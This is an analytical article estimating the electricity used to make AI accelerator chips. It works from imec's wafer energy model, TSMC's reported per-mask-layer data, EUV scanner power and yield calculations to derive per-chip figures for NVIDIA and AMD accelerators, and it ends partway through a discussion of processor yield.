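# Energy used in making AI chips, and whether fab electricity could limit their supply

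## How AI chips are made and how their energy use is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip package designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The processor starts as blank silicon in a factory, or fab, where machines spend months building transistors and wiring on it in layers. Fabs run day and night, and a big leading-edge fab, which makes the most advanced chips, can draw as much power as a city.

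Accelerators run in data centres all over the world, but only a few places can make them. Most of the processors come from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea. Running the chips therefore draws on many grids, but making them draws on only two or three, where even a small amount of electricity per chip could add up to a heavy load. How much electricity does it take to make one accelerator, and how much do the fabs already draw from their local grids? If demand for accelerators doubled or grew tenfold, would the fabs run short of power before they ran short of something else?

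### From bare wafer to server

The H100, which overtook the A100 as NVIDIA's main AI chip in 2023, is one example. It starts as a wafer, a disc of very pure crystalline silicon 300 mm (12 inches) across, with an area of about 707 cm². Specialist firms, the largest of them Japanese, grow the silicon crystal and slice it into wafers. The wafers then go to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other companies design.

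In the fab, each wafer goes through the same cycle many times. One machine deposits a thin film of insulator, metal or another material. Another adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography scanner projects a pattern onto it from a plate called a mask. Plasma etches away the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed, wet baths clean off the residue, and the wafer goes back for its next film. Each pattern makes one mask layer, and an advanced chip has dozens of them, with the transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above. *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 trade-association article by Yinug, puts the work on the wafer alone at up to 1,400 steps.

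The number of steps needed to make a chip depends on its node, the generation of manufacturing process. Node names such as N5 ("5 nanometre") and N3 are labels that don't have to match any dimension on the chip. In the generic 5 nm process that Rolin (2022) modelled for the Belgian research centre imec in *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing*, the closest metal lines repeat every 28 nm. Older scanners need two or more passes to print patterns that fine, with extra deposition and etching each time, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography can often print them in one. Rolin found that EUV slowed the growth in the number of steps from node to node, but EUV scanners use a lot of power, and electricity per wafer still rises in the model.

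A finished wafer holds a grid of identical chips, or dies. After electrical tests, a saw cuts them apart. The H100's processor die is unusually big, a little over 8 cm², so a wafer has room for only about sixty. Some will have defects, and the fraction that work is called the yield. Any count of energy per chip depends on the yield, because the energy used to make the defective dies is divided among the working ones. If 45 of 60 dies work, each accounts for 1/45 of the wafer's electricity instead of 1/60.

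The processor also needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight or more memory dies, ground thin and joined by vertical copper connections. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make these dies on separate wafers, and SK hynix and Samsung do this mainly in South Korea. The memory therefore goes through its own deposition, lithography and etching, in a different fab from the processor and usually on a different country's grid.

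Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's main method for accelerators is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Machines place the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a slab of silicon, which has much finer wiring than a circuit board, and mount the assembly on a base. TSMC does most of this in Taiwan too. Yield matters again here, and failures are more expensive because one bad joint can make a good processor and all its memory unusable. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the packages into servers. Eight H100s share one baseboard. In the later Blackwell generation, NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) in a single liquid-cooled system.

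Making an AI chip takes about half a year. Yinug says a wafer spends an average of 12 weeks in the fab, or 14 to 20 for advanced processes, and around 6 more in assembly, test and packaging. That makes up to 26 weeks from order to delivery. The electronic-components trade association ECIA gives a similar figure for assembly and test, 4 to 8 weeks. A chip that leaves the packaging line in December probably entered the fab in June or July.

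NVIDIA's competitors rely on the same few sites. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 both use TSMC's N3 node, and AI products of all kinds take just under 60% of that node's output in 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed a press report in August that TSMC could soon process 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, with NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom among the big customers. TSMC chose Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan, for its next node, N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

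### Power, energy and where the count stops

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. An eight-chip H100 baseboard typically draws 5,600 watts of power, so running it for all 8,760 hours of a year uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. At the scale of a grid, 1 gigawatt (GW) drawn all year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), where a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Grid planners use annual energy to calculate an industry's share of a country's electricity, and power to check whether supply can meet peak demand, such as on a hot evening. Fabs draw nearly constant power, so either figure can be estimated fairly well from the other.

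A chip's measured energy use also depends on which stages are counted. Rolin uses two boundaries. A gate-to-gate count covers the energy used inside the fab by the process machines, the utilities that serve them and the building. A cradle-to-gate count adds the energy used to mine raw materials and to make the wafers, gases and chemicals that the fab buys. Rolin excludes the energy used to make the machines and build the fab from both counts. Other studies include later stages. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026 by the French environment agency ADEME, includes distribution and disposal in the "embedded" impacts of a graphics card.

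Energy figures also depend on the unit used. Rolin notes that manufacturers prefer to count per wafer or per mask layer, whereas chip buyers want a figure per working die or per working square centimetre. Only the buyers' units account for yield, the share of dies that work.

People often run together three quantities that need to stay apart:

- Embodied energy is all the energy that goes into making a product, whether as electricity or as fuel.
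- Fab electricity is the part of it that fabs take as electric power, and so the part that loads the grids around them.
- Embodied carbon is the greenhouse gas from making the product, in kilograms of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), a unit that weights other gases by how strongly they warm the climate.

Companies mostly publish embodied carbon, which is the least helpful measure for a question about grids. Part of it comes from the gases that fabs use to etch wafers and clean their machines, some of which escape. One of them, nitrogen trifluoride, is about 17,000 times as potent as CO2. The rest depends on how the local power stations make their electricity. Imec's *The green transition of the IC industry* (2022) compares one advanced process under different conditions. If its emissions are 1.00 with carbon-heavy electricity and no treatment of the waste gases, destroying most of those gases lowers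 the total to 0.57, and switching to low-carbon electricity as well lowers it to 0.16. Imec also gives electricity's share of each total, which implies that the emissions from electricity fall from 0.44 to about 0.02, roughly eighteenfold. The fab still needs about as many kilowatt-hours, because the process is the same.

Carbon accounts sort emissions into three scopes. For a chipmaker, scope 1 covers emissions from its own site, mainly process gases. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and beyond, such as the production of its materials. Imec estimates that scopes 1 and 2 account for about 80% of emissions from chip manufacturing. The scope of an emission depends on which company is reporting it. Emissions from the power stations that supply a TSMC fab count as scope 2 for TSMC and scope 3 for NVIDIA.

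Scope 2 emissions can be counted in two ways. Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions of the local grid. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for clean energy it has paid for, even if that energy was generated far away. In an essay for the computer-architecture group SIGARCH, the computer scientist David Patterson reports that Google's electricity in 2023 came to 366 kg of CO2e per megawatt-hour by the location-based method and 135 by the market-based one. A fab owner that buys certificates from a distant wind farm can likewise cut its reported emissions without using any less electricity from the local grid.

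The essay also explains why two respectable studies reached opposite conclusions. A 2021 study concluded that most of cloud companies' emissions came from construction and hardware, while Patterson and colleagues at Google concluded that running AI hardware causes more emissions than making it. Some of the disagreement comes from green-energy certificates, which reduce the reported emissions from running the machines. Some also comes from timing, because life-cycle studies spread the emissions from making a machine over its years of service, while the company reports behind the 2021 study typically do not.

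### One chip, several figures

Carbon estimates for one chip can differ about fivefold, depending on whether they cover the processor alone or the whole card. *EcoServe* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared its own estimates for NVIDIA GPUs with those from ACT, a tool that researchers often use to model the carbon emissions from making chips. ACT's figure for the processor was only around 20% of the total for the whole card, which included memory, circuit board, power delivery and cooling. Both figures can be right, but people often don't say which one they are quoting.

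Counting the whole server instead of just the card raises the figure again. Google's study of its TPUs, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), gives embodied emissions of 386 to 1,101 kg CO2e across five configurations. The TPUs account for 208 to 585 kg of this and the host CPUs for most of the rest, so the wider boundary roughly doubles the result. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) lists the boundaries of twelve earlier studies of AI's footprint, which range from a bare GPU chip to an entire data centre. Three of the twelve left out manufacturing.

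Carbon footprint studies with nearly the same boundaries may still use different inputs. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives a cradle-to-gate total of 1,312 kg CO2e for a baseboard with eight H100s, or 164 kg each. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) gives 225 kg for one H100, also from cradle to gate. The totals are fairly close, but their components agree less well.

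| Part of one H100 (kg CO2e) | NVIDIA | Morand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 68 | 176 |
| Processor and other chips | 42 | 16 |
| Everything else | 54 | 33 |
| Total | 164 | 225 |

The memory figures differ by a factor of 2.6, and so do the figures for the processor, in the opposite direction. Morand and colleagues had to use what data were public. Their value for a square centimetre of processor comes from Intel's 14 nm production in Ireland in 2016 and 2017, which is probably too low for a 5 nm die from Taiwan. Their memory density is an average for 2015 to 2021, and newer memory fits more gigabytes into the same area. There may be a plainer reason too. With their published parameters, 176 kg corresponds to a card with 96 GB of memory, and the cards in NVIDIA's count have 80 GB. Redoing the sum with 80 GB gives 147 kg for memory and about 197 kg in all, which closes nearly half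 the gap. (They do not discuss this; it is an inference from their formula.)

NVIDIA's breakdown is the more believable of the two because it uses data from the company's suppliers. But it too is partly modeled, since the consultants who prepared it took some of their fab emissions figures from imec's model. Outsiders cannot recalculate the result because, as Falk and colleagues complain, NVIDIA discloses too little about its assumptions.

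None of these carbon figures converts directly into load on a grid. About 18% of NVIDIA's total comes from cooling parts, which are mostly metal. The heatsink that Falk and colleagues took off an A100 was 98% copper by weight. Smelters and metalworkers use the energy needed to make these parts, not chip fabs. Memory, by contrast, is made in chip fabs. It accounts for 42% of the H100 baseboard's footprint and 49% of the 2,274 kg in NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, which covers eight chips of the following generation. If memory's share of the electricity is similar to its share of the carbon, counting only TSMC's fabs would miss a large part of the electricity used to make an accelerator, and much of the missing part would be in South Korea.

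## How much electricity one wafer takes

A model from imec, which adds up the electricity every machine uses at every step, gives roughly 2,000 kWh for a 5 nm or 3 nm wafer, the kind AI processors are made from. TSMC's reports of how much electricity its fabs used for each layer they patterned suggest closer to 3,000 kWh. A good part of the gap depends on how busy the fabs are.

### Where a fab's electricity goes

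Process tools, the machines that work on the wafer itself, use electricity in many ways. Furnaces heat the wafers, etchers use radio-frequency power to sustain a plasma above them, and scanners power lasers. Most deposition and etching happens in a vacuum, so the tools also need pumps, which usually sit on the floor below and run whether or not a wafer is in the chamber.

The pumps send used gas to scrubbers, which break down toxic and planet-warming gases before they reach the air. Many scrubbers do this with electric heat. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, its electric scrubbers stand by at 700 to 1,000 °C, and the backup units used to stay hot too in case a main unit failed. TSMC now lets the backups cool and reheats them quickly if needed. It applied this to 2,444 units in 2025 and saved 85 GWh. If that is a yearly figure, the saving averages about 4 kW per unit.

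Nearly all the electricity turns into heat inside the building, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Chillers cool water, pumps circulate it around the tools, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The cleanroom also needs a constant flow of filtered air at a steady temperature and humidity. Fans replace the air lost through the tools' exhaust, and in a Taiwanese summer the incoming air needs a lot of cooling and drying. Many steps end with a rinse in ultrapure water, which has had nearly all its impurities removed. TSMC used 153 litres of water per mask layer in 2025, and purifying and recycling it takes power for pumps and membranes.

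Process tools use a little over half of the total. In *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing*, Gallagher used the 2025 version of imec's model and found that 40 to 50% of the electricity went to uses other than the process. Gallagher's chart groups these uses under infrastructure and utilities, without separate shares for cooling, air and water. Where to draw the line between process and facility is also partly a matter of judgment. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, which accompanies a report on AI chip production, counts vacuum pumps as facility equipment, along with cooling, though a pump could equally be counted as part of the tool it serves.

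A fab cannot cut much of its electricity use when orders fall, because it has to keep the air clean in the whole cleanroom however few wafers are in it. Electricity per wafer therefore rises when a fab runs below capacity, and the increase is large in TSMC's data.

### Adding up the steps

Imec's method starts from the process flow, the ordered list of everything that happens to a wafer. For each step, it multiplies the tool's average power by the time the tool spends on one wafer, and then it adds up the results:

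E = P₁t₁ + P₂t₂ + … + Pₙtₙ

As a round-number example, a tool that draws 60 kW and processes 30 wafers an hour uses 2 kWh per wafer per pass. If each wafer goes through it 20 times, the tool adds 40 kWh to the wafer's total. Imec took its data from its own 300 mm fab and from equipment suppliers. It used the tools' actual average power draw, which is usually well below the maximum on the nameplate.

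Imec presented this model at a conference in December 2020. Greenpeace's appendix reproduces the model's results in kWh per square centimetre, including facility equipment. The last column below shows the results per 300 mm wafer, calculated using an area of 707 cm² and rounded to the nearest ten kWh.

| Node in imec's 2020 model | kWh per cm² | kWh per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 0.943 | 670 |
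| 20 nm | 1.146 | 810 |
| 14 nm | 1.134 | 800 |
| 10 nm | 1.465 | 1,040 |
| 8 nm (EUV) | 1.639 | 1,160 |
| 7 nm (EUV) | 2.098 | 1,480 |
| 6 nm | 2.767 | 1,960 |
| 5 nm | 2.871 | 2,030 |
| 3 nm | 3.273 | 2,310 |

A 5 nm wafer takes three times as much electricity as a 28 nm wafer because the transistors, the contacts just above them and the metal wiring on top all take more steps to make. Electricity per transistor still falls, because more transistors fit into each square centimetre, although imec found that this improvement levels off at 3 nm and 2 nm. For AI processors, electricity per square centimetre matters more, because their designers use the extra density to put more transistors on the die instead of shrinking it. The biggest dies are already close to the 8.58 cm² that a scanner can print at once.

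The 3 nm figure of 2,310 kWh may actually be for 2 nm. Imec's own summary of the work shows electricity rising by a factor of 3.46 from 28 nm to 2 nm, but Greenpeace's table gives a factor of 3.47 for 3 nm. Either a 2 nm wafer takes no more electricity than a 3 nm one, which would be odd given the trend, or one of the documents has the node label off by one generation. If the label is off, imec's 3 nm value would be about 2,030 kWh.

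The model was also partly a forecast, because imec had to guess which techniques chipmakers would adopt. TSMC counted 2023 as its second year of volume production at 3 nm, so it had not begun that production when imec made its calculations. Imec acknowledged that its process choices were uncertain from 5 nm onwards.

### A newer figure for 3 nm

Imec has since rebuilt the model, and a later result makes it possible to work out a second estimate. Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin, in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, a set of slides from 2024, give the footprint of an N3 wafer as 1,941 kg of CO2e, with 53% of it from electricity. They assume that each kilowatt-hour emits 0.509 kg, an average for the industry. The electricity is then:

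1,941 kg × 0.53 ÷ 0.509 kg per kWh ≈ 2,020 kWh

In the same slides, when the modelled fab destroys its waste gases, the footprint falls to 1,420 kg and electricity's share rises to 72%, which works out at 2,010 kWh. This agrees with the earlier estimate, as it should for the same process. A version with French electricity, at 0.052 kg per kWh, gives about 2,300 kWh. That result deserves less weight because such clean electricity makes up only 23% of a much smaller footprint, so each percentage point of rounding in the share changes the result by 100 kWh.

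The newest version of the model may give even lower values. Gallagher's 2025 chart of electricity per wafer runs from 28 nm to A14, the node after N2, on a scale that stops at 2,000 kWh. If every bar fits on that scale, even a 2 nm wafer takes less electricity than the 2020 model estimated for a 3 nm wafer. This is consistent with *Sustainability work puts numbers on chipmaking production at IEDM* (Edwards, 2023), which reported that an earlier version of imec's model gave lower emissions than several previous studies, in one case by as much as half for the nodes from 28 to 10 nm.

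Imec's estimates for a leading-edge wafer have stayed close to 2,000 kWh or gradually fallen below it. But the modeled fab is well run. In charting the effect of yield, Gallagher and colleagues assumed a high-volume fab that starts 60,000 wafers a month. A real fab runs well below its planned output for its first year or two, and may fall short again in a slump.

### What EUV scanners add and save

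The lithography scanner uses more electricity than any other kind of tool at N3, according to Gallagher and colleagues. An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin, and very little of the energy reaches the wafer. Imec put an EUV scanner's power use at about ten times that of the older kind, which uses 193 nm laser light.

EUV can still be worth the electricity it uses, because an older scanner can print the finest lines only with many extra processing steps. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the scanner prints widely spaced lines. Other tools coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original line, leaving two thinner ones, then repeat the process to get four. A single EUV exposure eliminates those rounds, along with the pumps and scrubbers that serve them.

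Whether EUV uses less electricity than quadruple patterning depends on how fast the EUV scanner works. The scanner draws roughly the same power at 80 wafers an hour as at 160, so it uses less electricity per wafer at higher speeds. For the tightest metal wiring, imec calculated that the two methods use the same amount of electricity at about 110 wafers an hour.

Scanners have since become much faster. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, a speaker said that the company's NXE:3800E raised productivity from 160 to 220 wafers an hour. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the same machine's energy use as 5.5 kWh per wafer pass in 2025, down from 5.9 the year before but still above the target of 5.1. If both figures describe the same conditions, the scanner draws about 1.2 MW. At imec's break-even rate of 110 wafers an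 hour, a machine with that power would use 11 kWh per pass.

EUV's share of a whole wafer's electricity is harder to estimate. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec presents levers to reduce the CO2 equivalent footprint of lithography* (2024) reports that slowing the EUV scanners by 20% in imec's model raises an advanced wafer's emissions from electricity by just over 6%. A scanner that is 20% slower spends 25% longer on each wafer, so if nothing else changes, EUV must account for about a quarter of the total (6 ÷ 25), or some 500 kWh. But at ASML's 5.5 kWh per pass, 500 kWh would be enough for about 90 exposures, several times the number of EUV exposures in a 3 nm process. Imec's model probably has slower scanners, and it includes the utilities that support them, which ASML's figure may leave out. Some of the gap could also reflect real efficiency gains since 2024, in which case the model now overstates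 EUV's electricity use.

At the smallest nodes, some patterns are too fine for one EUV exposure, just as some 7 nm patterns were for the scanners before EUV. The wafer then needs two exposures, with an etch after each. High-NA scanners avoid the second exposure because they have a higher numerical aperture (NA), which means their optics gather a wider cone of light and print finer detail. In imec's model, using one high-NA exposure instead of two exposures for vias (the vertical connections between wiring levels) cuts emissions from that group of steps by about 30%, even though the high-NA scanner draws more power. The 30% applies only to those steps, not to the whole wafer.

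High-NA has had little effect on AI chips so far. ASML shipped its first fully specified high-NA scanner, the EXE:5200B, in 2025, and customers processed over 400,000 wafers on high-NA machines that year as the technology moved towards volume production, according to Asianet Newsable. Chipmakers also have cheaper ways to avoid a double exposure. Edwards reports that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, used imec's software to estimate that its Sculpta system, which replaces some double patterning, saves around 15 kWh per wafer. That is less than 1% of the electricity used to make an N3 wafer.

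### TSMC's measured electricity

TSMC publishes its average electricity use per mask layer, converting smaller wafers to their 300 mm equivalent. The average covers its research centre and its fabs in Taiwan and abroad, and includes both old and new processes.

The table also shows the number of layers TSMC must have produced, which we calculated from the 2024 and 2025 reports by dividing its total electricity use by the electricity per layer. The table's energy efficiency index is TSMC's own and covers its 5 nm process. It tracks layers per kilowatt-hour, with 2020, the first year of production, set to 1.0.

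| Year | kWh per mask layer | Implied layers (millions) | N5 efficiency (2020 = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25.9 | 698 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 27.7 | 761 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 40.5 | 573 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 37.1 | 689 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 34.7 | 829 | 1.8 |

Electricity use per layer rose 46% in 2023, while TSMC's total electricity use rose 10%. The likely cause of the per-layer increase is 3 nm production, which was still building up to full volume. A new fab has to run its cleanroom, cooling and pumps long before it produces many wafers, and a 3 nm layer also takes more electricity than a layer on an older process.

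Most of the jump, about 10 kWh out of 13, came from a 25% fall in the number of layers TSMC produced, rather than from 3 nm. If TSMC had produced as many layers in 2023 as in 2022, the extra electricity would have raised the average from 27.7 to only 30.5 kWh. Demand for chips slumped in 2023. TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* attributes the larger carbon footprints of the company's processes at 7 nm and above to low use of capacity. On the company's earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, management gave both lower utilisation and the 3 nm build-up as reasons for thinner profit margins.

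The 5 nm process provides the best evidence because it was in its fourth year and had no start-up problems left. Its efficiency fell from 1.6 back to 1.0, so each layer took 60% more electricity than the year before. Efficiency recovered fully in 2024. No change in the process could plausibly explain both the fall and the recovery, so the most likely cause is that the fabs were running further below capacity.

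TSMC's average electricity use per layer has fallen since 2023 as demand recovered, but in 2025 it was still 25% above its 2022 level. Part of the reason is that TSMC is building many new fabs, which use electricity before they start full production. Its 2025 report gives no figure for their electricity use, but it does give one for their water use. Several new sites, including the first 2 nm fabs and the one in Arizona, used about 20% of the company's tap water. Without them, water use per layer would have been 122 litres instead of 153. If they used a similar share of the electricity, the other fabs used about 28 kWh per layer, almost exactly the 2022 figure. Electricity use may not follow water use that closely, but the comparison suggests that TSMC's established fabs have not become less efficient.

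### Dividing by wafers

A cruder check is to divide all the electricity TSMC uses by the number of wafers it makes. TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index* gives total production of about 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2024. With 25.6 TWh of electricity, that is about 1,500 kWh per wafer.

The true average must be higher, because the 17 million looks like the fabs' capacity rather than their actual production. The index shows production rising from 15 million wafers in 2022 to 16 million in 2023, even though the number of layers fell by a quarter that year. Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) lists nearly the same number as capacity, more than 16 million wafers in 2024. The right divisor is shipments. If TSMC shipped three-quarters of its capacity, for example, the average would be 2,000 kWh.

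Even 1,500 kWh is high for an average, because it matches imec's 2020 figure for a 7 nm wafer and much of TSMC's production uses older processes that need half as much electricity or less. TSMC uses more electricity per wafer than the model predicts for several reasons besides unfilled capacity. Its total includes research, offices and the plants that package chips. Fabs also run test wafers that no customer buys, and scrap wafers that fail partway through production. Finally, the modelled process is generic, so TSMC's own may have more steps.

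### How processes improve with age

The efficiency index also rises as TSMC gains experience with a process. In 2025, its sixth year, the 5 nm process produced 1.8 times as many layers per kilowatt-hour as in its first, so each layer took 44% less electricity. TSMC aims to double the efficiency of every process after five years of volume production, but 5 nm had reached only 1.6 times its first-year efficiency by year five.

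The 3 nm process reached 1.5 in its second year, well above the target of 1.2. That is faster than 5 nm, but the comparison may overstate the difference. The 2025 report counts 2025 as the second year, whereas the company's annual report had already counted 2023 as the second. The baseline therefore seems to be 2024, after the least efficient months of the start-up.

TSMC's carbon footprints per wafer show the same learning from another angle. They run from raw materials to the finished wafer.

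| Process (kg CO2e per wafer) | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7–N10 | 2,093 | 3,185 | 1,966 |
| N5 | 5,793 | 3,148 | 1,702 |
| N3 | – | 4,460 | 2,109 |

The 5 nm process had by far its largest footprint in 2020, when production was just starting. The footprint of the 7 to 10 nm group rose in the slump of 2023 and then fell again. The sum of the three footprints fell by 46.5% between 2023 and 2025, which is the reduction TSMC reports for its advanced fabs. Cleaner electricity can explain only a little of this. The emission factor TSMC uses for Taiwan's grid fell by 4% between its last two reports, and renewables still made up only 11.4% of the power it used in Taiwan in 2025. Fuller fabs and more efficient processes probably caused most of the reduction, although a change in accounting could also have contributed without outsiders seeing it.

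Some of the improvement comes from engineering. TSMC carried out 2,141 energy-saving measures in 2025 and estimates they save about 900 GWh a year, around 3% of its electricity. Just over half of that, 460 GWh, came from specifying more efficient pumps and other components for new tools, which limits the electricity those tools add but doesn't reduce consumption from the previous year's level. Another 91 GWh came from adjusting exhaust and cooling water at existing fabs. The company's total use still rose by about 3,200 GWh.

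AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reported that TSMC had also cut the power use of its EUV scanners by 24%, without saying how, and planned to make each scanner 1.5 times as energy-efficient per wafer. TSMC's newer programme links the scanners to the fab's scheduling system, so that they draw less power when production does not need it. TSMC (2025) reports a 44% cut in momentary power and, from a trial in one fab, a saving of 8% of a scanner's annual energy. The 2025 sustainability report calls the 44% a reduction in peak power and the 8% an upper limit. Electricity per wafer depends on the annual saving, which is modest because a busy scanner is rarely idle. TSMC expects to save 190 GWh in total by 2030, or about 40 GWh a year, little more than a thousandth of what the company uses.

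Imec's work on cleaning steps suggests that single improvements save similar amounts. Gallagher estimates that a better recipe for a tenth of the wet steps in a 28 nm process would save about 6 million kWh a year in a fab that makes a million wafers annually, or about 6 kWh of the several hundred used per wafer. Such savings add up over a process's lifetime, but a slump can cancel years of them, as it did at 5 nm in 2023.

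### A range for one leading-edge wafer

The simplest way to estimate the electricity used to make a 5 nm or 3 nm wafer is to multiply TSMC's 2025 average of 34.7 kWh per mask layer by the number of layers. This gives about 2,800 kWh for an assumed 80 layers, 2,100 kWh for 60 and 3,500 kWh for 100. The estimate may be too low for the newest wafers because the average includes older processes, whose layers take less electricity. It could instead be too high because the average also includes electricity used for research and by fabs that are still starting up.

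Electricity use can also be estimated from the wafers' carbon footprints. In its 2024 report, TSMC attributed 84% of its wafers' footprint to manufacturing and the rest to raw materials. In 2025, electricity accounted for 84% of its manufacturing emissions. Applying both shares to the 1,702 kg footprint of a 5 nm wafer gives about 1,200 kg from electricity, or 2,530 kWh at TSMC's emission factor for Taiwan of 0.474 kg per kWh. Including the 11.4% of its Taiwanese electricity that was renewable, and so presumably counted as having zero emissions, raises the estimate to about 2,900 kWh. The same method gives 3,500 kWh for a 3 nm wafer.

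These numbers are rough because they apply company-wide shares to single processes, and one of the shares comes from an earlier year. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both give about 2,000 to 3,500 kWh, and imec's model gives a figure at the bottom of that range, as expected for a full and efficient fab. Later sections therefore use this range for a leading-edge wafer, with 2,800 kWh as the central value. A new or half-empty fab can use far more per wafer. For a 3 nm wafer in 2023, the carbon-based method gives more than 6,500 kWh with that year's shares and grid factor.

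Memory wafers need a separate range, which rests on less evidence. Greenpeace's appendix uses imec's 10 nm value, about 1,040 kWh per wafer, on the grounds that memory makers have stayed at what they call 10 nm-class processes. The two uses of "10 nm" are only partly comparable, because imec modelled processors and memory wafers go through different steps. The value also excludes EUV scanners, which memory makers now buy. If memory fabs use more electricity than imec's model predicts, by as much as TSMC's fabs might, a wafer could take up to about 1,800 kWh, so 1,000 to 1,800 kWh is a reasonable working range.

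## How much electricity one finished accelerator takes

An accelerator's dies come from at least two kinds of wafer, which take different amounts of electricity and give different numbers of working dies. The calculation therefore handles each type of die separately and then adds the results:

energy per accelerator = (kWh per wafer ÷ good dies per wafer) × dies per package ÷ packaging yield

Dividing by the number of good dies accounts for yield on the wafer. Dividing by the packaging yield, the share of finished packages that work, accounts for later failures. If one package in ten fails, the fabs have to make dies for ten packages to get nine that work. The three types of die that matter most are the processor, the memory dies in the HBM stacks, and the base die under each stack, which connects it to the processor.

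### The H100, worked through

The researcher Alex de Vries made a detailed public estimate for *Chipping Point* (Katrin W., Summer J. and colleagues, 2025), a Greenpeace report on the electricity used to make AI chips, and explained the method in its appendix. De Vries assumed that 57 H100 processors fit on a wafer and that 46.4% of them work. The memory dies measure only 11 by 11 mm, so 476 fit on a wafer. SK hynix had said that its yield for HBM3E, a recent kind of HBM, was close to 80%. De Vries used that figure for the H100's memory too, as the combined yield for making and stacking the dies.

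Each H100 has five memory stacks, each with eight memory dies and one base die, for a total of 40 memory dies and five base dies. De Vries took the electricity per wafer from imec's 2020 model, using the 5 nm figure for the processor and the 10 nm figure for all the dies in the stacks, and assumed that 99% of packages work.

| Part of the H100 | kWh per wafer | Good dies per wafer | kWh per good die | Dies needed | kWh per H100 |
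|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2,030 | 26.4 | 76.7 | 1 | 77.5 |
| Memory dies | 1,036 | 380.8 | 2.72 | 40 | 109.9 |
| Base dies | 1,036 | 380.8 | 2.72 | 5 | 13.7 |
| Total | | | | | 201 |

For the estimated 600,000 H100s produced in 2023, the appendix lists 46.5 GWh for processors, 65.9 GWh for memory and 8.2 GWh for base dies. The total is 120.6 GWh, which is the same 201 kWh per H100.

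The memory stacks take 61% of the total, more than the processor does. Each memory die accounts for less than 3 kWh, but the stacks contain many of them.

### The B200 and other accelerators

The B200 joins two processor dies, each about as big as the H100's, and has eight memory stacks to the H100's five. De Vries estimated that making 450,000 of them takes 174.6 GWh, or 388 kWh each. The table shows per-unit figures calculated in the same way from the appendix's other totals.

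| kWh per accelerator | Processor dies | Memory dies | Base dies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 57 | 82 | 10 | 149 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 78 | 110 | 14 | 201 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 78 | 132 | 17 | 226 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 170 | 193 | 24 | 388 |
| AMD MI300X | 123 | 176 | 22 | 321 |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, so the whole difference between them comes from memory fabs.

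De Vries's wafer counts for the B200 are consistent only with a packaging yield of 90%, lower than the 99% used for the H100. At 99%, the B200 would take 353 kWh. The lower yield is reasonable for a bigger package, as the next part shows.

The MI300X figure is probably too low. The appendix bases it on stacks of eight memory dies, but the imec study *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026) modelled a package based on the MI300X with stacks of twelve. TechInsights' *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Advanced AI Chips* (2025) counts 129 dies in an MI300X, which also fits stacks of twelve much better. Using 50% more memory dies would raise the total from 321 to about 410 kWh.

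### Testing the inputs

The processor's yield is easy to challenge. De Vries used a defect density of 0.1 per cm², from an article published in August 2020, when TSMC's 5 nm process was in its first year of production. With the dimensions in the appendix, the die covers 8.23 cm² and has 0.823 defects on average. Murphy's model, a standard yield formula, then gives the 46.4%:

yield = ((1 − e^(−0.823)) ÷ 0.823)² = 0.464

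TSMC has had years to improve since then. If it has halved the defect density, the formula gives 67%.

The formula also treats every die with a defect as scrap, whereas NVIDIA can sell many of them. Much of a GPU consists of identical compute blocks, and NVIDIA can switch off a faulty one if the design has spares. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) counts what look like 124 blocks on each die in NVIDIA's diagram of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Only about 112 seem to be in use, which would leave roughly a tenth as spares.

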